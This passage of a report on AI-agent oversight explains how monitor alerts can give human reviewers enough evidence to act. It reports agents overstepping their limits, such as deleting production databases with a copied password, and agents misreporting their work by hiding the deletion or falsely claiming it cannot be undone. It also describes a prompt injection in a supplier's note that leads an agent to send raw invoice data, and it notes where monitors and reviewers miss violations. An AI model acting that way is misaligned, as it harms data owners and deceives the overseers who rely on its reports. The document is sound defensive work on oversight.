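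A company could easily copy MASAI's method of deciding how many people read each case by sending its highest-scoring transcripts to two reviewers. But if both saw the same pointers, both might skip the same passages. Hiding the pointers from one of them, as ScreenTrustCAD hid the AI's results, would make the second reading more independent. That reading would take 30 minutes instead of 7, based on the earlier figures. Doing this for the five highest-scoring alerts each week would add two and a half hours of work, which a company could manage, though the second reviewer would still see only a small part of each transcript.

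## What an alert must contain for a reviewer to act on it

After reading the right passage, a reviewer must decide whether to dismiss the alert, ask for more information, escalate the alert, contain the harm by stopping the agent or cutting off its access, or undo what the agent did. An alert is actionable if it contains enough information for the reviewer to choose one of these responses and carry it out, or if it identifies the missing fact and who can supply it.

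| Decision | What the alert must show |
|---|---|
| Dismiss | The action, its real effect, and the approval or other fact that makes it acceptable |
| Ask for more | The fact that would settle the question, and the person or system that has it |
| Escalate | The action, its effect, the instruction or rule it broke, and the steps that connect them |
| Contain | Whether the harm is over, continuing or still to come, and which process or password to shut off |
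| Undo | What changed, which backups exist, and what a restoration would overwrite |

### Evidence for each decision

The fact that justifies dismissing an alert often isn't in the record that triggered it. In one of the cases that Moosmann and colleagues gave to security analysts, a machine on the company's own network had set off 15 alerts by probing other machines. The alerts looked worth pursuing, but an analyst could dismiss them at once after learning from the company's equipment list that the machine was a scanner that looks for weaknesses on a schedule. Analysts interviewed for *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) complained that they often can't recognise a false alert without knowing what a machine is for. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a tool that suggests which background facts to check, raised the accuracy of 13 non-experts by 21.1% and cut their time per alert by 24%.

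Reviewers may not realise that they need a missing fact. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made the automatic checks fail, but often missed those that passed, and were highly confident when they did. Many ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. An alert should therefore name the specific check that would show whether there is a problem, such as asking the database team whether it approved a deletion.

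The agent's own account is poor evidence for a reviewer trying to contain and undo harm. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how an agent reacted after misusing files, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it made false statements about what had happened. In the cases where they knew whether the damage was recoverable, it was easy to undo in 31%, took substantial effort to undo in 29%, and could not be fully undone in 40%.

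Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes the opposite problem in April 2026, when one command deleted both the live data and its backups, which were on the same storage volume. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends marking each proposed action green, yellow or red according to how easily someone could undo it. The colour is only useful if it is based on information from the backup system and someone has checked that the backup works.

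A score supports none of these decisions by itself, partly because the right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula for the probability above which an analyst should escalate:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed problem)

If a missed problem is ten times as bad as a false alarm, reviewers should escalate any alert with more than a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of being real. At the invented company, 14% of filtered alerts are real, so reviewers should escalate by default and dismiss an alert only when they find evidence that clears it. To use an alert's score in this decision, the company would first have to check how often alerts with that score turn out to be real, because a score of 92 out of 100 doesn't mean a 92% chance of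 a real problem. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their approach only in a simulation, with fixed rules in place of analysts.

The amount of evidence a reviewer needs also depends on the decision. Changing a password wastes only a few minutes if the alert is false, so a reviewer can do it on weak evidence. Taking a production database offline requires much stronger evidence.

### Isolating the events that allow a response

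Security researchers have worked on a similar problem with computer logs. Some intrusion detectors turn a log into a graph, with programs, files and network addresses as points and the interactions between them as lines. *ORTHRUS*, a paper on one such detector, notes that companies were reluctant to adopt these systems despite near-perfect reported accuracy. It blames poor "quality of attribution", which it defines by how much effort an analyst needs to investigate an alert.

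In *Cutting the Fuse*, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) try to reduce an alert to the few interactions that an analyst could block. Their system, ProvX, searches a graph of interactions for the smallest set whose removal changes the detector's verdict from malicious to harmless. It gives every interaction an adjustable weight, then tunes the weights to change the verdict while altering as little of the graph as possible.

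In one example, a malicious browser extension interacted with a command shell and launched a program that contacted the attacker's server. Removing part of the extension's interaction with the shell didn't clear the alert, but removing one of those interactions together with the program's launch cleared it, so the analyst would have two events to examine first. Because the search tests combinations of lines, it is less likely to miss evidence that matters only as part of a group than a search that deletes one line at a time.

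At best, ProvX found just over 70% of the known attack steps, and removing the lines it chose changed the detector's verdict for 45.74% of alerts on average. Wu and colleagues also warn that changing a detector's verdict doesn't prove that blocking the same events would stop a real attack. In the invented 400-step run, removing the deletion from the transcript might clear the alert, but the rows would already be gone. The useful response is to restore them and change the production password, which the agent found 193 steps before the deletion.

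### Approval screens built around consequences

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how to show people the history behind an agent's action. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself is suspicious.

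The researchers compared four screens, with 20 volunteers using each. Every volunteer approved or rejected 12 proposed actions, half of them malicious. The first screen had a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log in time order.

The fourth screen, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the result. It quoted the user's restriction and showed the exact action. It also stated in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the events behind that statement. It included no verdict on whether the action broke the restriction.

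| Screen | Malicious actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging the facts by consequence was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, but this could be chance. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the drop was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. The evidence that the arrangement saved time is somewhat stronger.

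People also rejected harmless actions slightly more often as the screens became more detailed. Half the proposals were malicious, and overall accuracy rose from 68.3% on the first screen to 80.8% on the last. If only 14% had been malicious, as in the invented company's filtered alerts, accuracy would have been 84% or 85% on all four screens. The more detailed screens would still have been worth using, because people would have missed fewer violations in exchange for more false alarms, which usually do less harm.

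The unpaid volunteers were recruited through social media and judged workflows of at most 12 steps. Professional reviewers who seldom see a violation may behave differently.

### One highlight or a linked chain

Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, which are visible in the proposed action, from cumulative ones, which depend on earlier steps. A single highlight can be enough for a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, but for a cumulative violation it leaves out relevant evidence from other steps.

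The consequence screen didn't help with the hardest cumulative cases, where a violation depended on several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 malicious actions with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence screen. Thirty decisions are too few to rule out a benefit, but the researchers suspect that one sentence compresses such a history too much, and they suggest showing the derivation step by step.

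For an alert, that would mean a chain of spans with the connection between each pair written out. In the invented run, the chain would start with the rule about production at step 40, continue to step 112, where the agent copied the password into its script, and end at step 305, where the script used that password. A reviewer could open each span and check each connection. With only three separate highlights, the reviewer would have to work out the connections.

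To build such a chain, the monitor needs a record of where information came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor keeps this record automatically, with each file the agent writes inheriting the sources of everything that went into it. In scripted tests, the monitor caught 86.2% of cumulative violations, compared with 60.0% without the inherited sources and 37.5% without the user's restriction. False alerts also tripled without the restriction, so the restriction belongs in the monitor's input as well as in the alert.

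Each span also needs a label identifying what it is about. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on reviewing restaurant recommendations against excerpts from customer reviews. When the excerpts didn't name the restaurant, the models gave this as a reason for about 60% of their wrong rejections. Adding the names eliminated that complaint and sharply reduced wrong rejections, though some models still rejected many correct recommendations. People may react differently, but a reviewer who sees a deletion command without a "staging" or "production" label also can't tell which environment it affects.

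If an alert cites a chain of three passages, and the monitor identifies each one correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. A neat sequence may also look more convincing than it should. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of summarising a web agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

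### Design choices and their costs

The fact-checking experiments suggest that an alert should show the evidence before the verdict, since quotations alone helped people without making them repeat the AI's mistakes. A reviewer who sees only a passage may not know what to look for, so the alert can also name the rule in question, as the consequence screen did, and leave the reviewer to decide whether the agent broke it.

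A company can go further and ask reviewers to write down a first judgement before they see the monitor's reasoning. The argument for this is that people tend to stay close to an explanation they have already read, and are less likely to abandon a judgement without noticing once they have written it down. If reviewers also have to cite the step or outside fact that justifies a dismissal, a colleague can later use the record to check whether the reason was right, which matters because analysts often reach the correct decision for the wrong reason. But the mammogram studies found that people may look less carefully the first time if they know help is coming. Reviewers may also cling to a first judgement that the monitor's reasoning would have corrected.

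An alert should link to the full transcript because any selection of passages may leave out something important, and reviewers will check more if checking takes one click. But easy navigation doesn't guarantee better judgement. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, 12 people used an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the older display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A company should therefore measure whether reviewers open the links and whether doing so changes their decisions.

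A random sample of unmarked steps could reveal what the monitor overlooked, but it works well only for problems spread across many steps. Ten random steps from a 400-step transcript have a 2.5% chance of including one particular step, such as one that leaks a password. If a tenth of the steps are part of the problem, as they might be when an agent copies a customer list one address at a time, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. For a single hidden action, running a second monitor would be a better use of the time.

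Planted test alerts make harmful cases less rare and show how many of them reviewers miss. If the invented company adds five harmful test cases to its 50 weekly alerts, the share that deserves escalation rises from 14% to 22%. Some tests should contain a wrong pointer or an incomplete summary, which Hossain and colleagues say is the necessary next experiment for their own screen. Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, or dismiss a real attack as a test, so tests have to resemble real alerts and reviewers should escalate a suspected test like any other case. At five tests a week, the company would need 12 weeks to collect the 60 results that give a reasonably precise estimate of how many harmful cases reviewers miss.

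Finally, a monitor should be able to attach the label "no single passage". If it must always highlight something, it will highlight an arbitrary step when the harm lies in a pattern or an omission. Hossain and colleagues' monitor similarly returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete, instead of treating the action as safe or as a violation. However, reviewers may take the label as a sign of a weak alert, and a monitor could use it to avoid difficult searches. By the earlier time estimates, the label saves time whenever the best available pointer has less than a 23% chance of being right. An alert with this label should still describe the pattern or omission.

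These estimates use the company's 50 alerts a week. The minutes for writing judgements and following links are guesses that a company would have to replace with its own measurements.

| Design choice | Assumption | Change in weekly review time |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before verdict | Same text in a different order | None |
| First judgement before reasoning | 1 minute on each of 50 alerts | 50 minutes more |
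| Links into the transcript | 2 minutes on each of 50 alerts | 1 hour 40 minutes more |
| Random unmarked steps | 10 steps in each of 5 transcripts, at 15 minutes a transcript | 1 hour 15 minutes more |
| Planted test alerts | 5 tests at 7 minutes each | 35 minutes more |
| "No single passage" label | 5 alerts at 30 minutes instead of 37 | 35 minutes less |

If the other 45 alerts have correct pointers, the week's review takes about 12 hours, compared with 25 hours for all 50 alerts without pointers. A company with less time could drop the random steps first, because reviewing them seldom reveals a single hidden action.

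### One alert written three ways

Suppose the monitor flags the invented run in which the agent deleted production rows. As a bare score, the alert might read:

> Run 7731. Suspicion score: 92 out of 100.

The reviewer has to search 400 steps for the reason. Adding a highlight removes most of that search:

> Run 7731. Suspicion score: 92 out of 100. Step 305: **clean-up script executed; 12,000 rows deleted.**

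The reviewer can now see the action, but the user had asked the agent to delete old accounts. Nothing in the alert shows that the rows belonged to customers, so a hurried reviewer could reasonably close it.

The full version needs facts from outside the transcript. Suppose the database's log confirms the deletion at 14:10, and the backup service lists a separately stored copy from 02:00.

| Part of the alert | Content, with a link to each step or log |
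|---|---|
| Task | Remove old test accounts from the staging database |
| Action and effect | Step 305: the agent ran its script on **production**. The database log confirms that this deleted 12,000 customer rows at 14:10 |
| Rule in question | Step 40: nobody may touch production without the database team's approval |
| Connection | Step 112: the agent found the production password and copied it into the script. Step 305: the script used that password |
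| Agent's report | Step 390: the agent reported success and didn't mention production |
| Missing fact | No approval in the transcript. The monitor can't see the database team's own records. Ask the team's duty engineer |
| State of the harm | The deletion is complete and the run has ended. The password still works and remains in the script |
| Recovery | Separate backup from 02:00, not yet tested. Restoring the whole database would overwrite changes made since then |
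| Hidden until the first judgement | The score and the monitor's reasoning |

The alert takes about a minute to read. The reviewer can have the password changed immediately, since that does little harm even if the deletion was authorised, and ask the duty engineer whether the team approved the deletion. If it did not, the reviewer escalates the case, and the database team tests the backup and restores only the missing rows. If it did, the reviewer dismisses the alert and records the approval as the reason, but the password still has to be changed because it is in a script.
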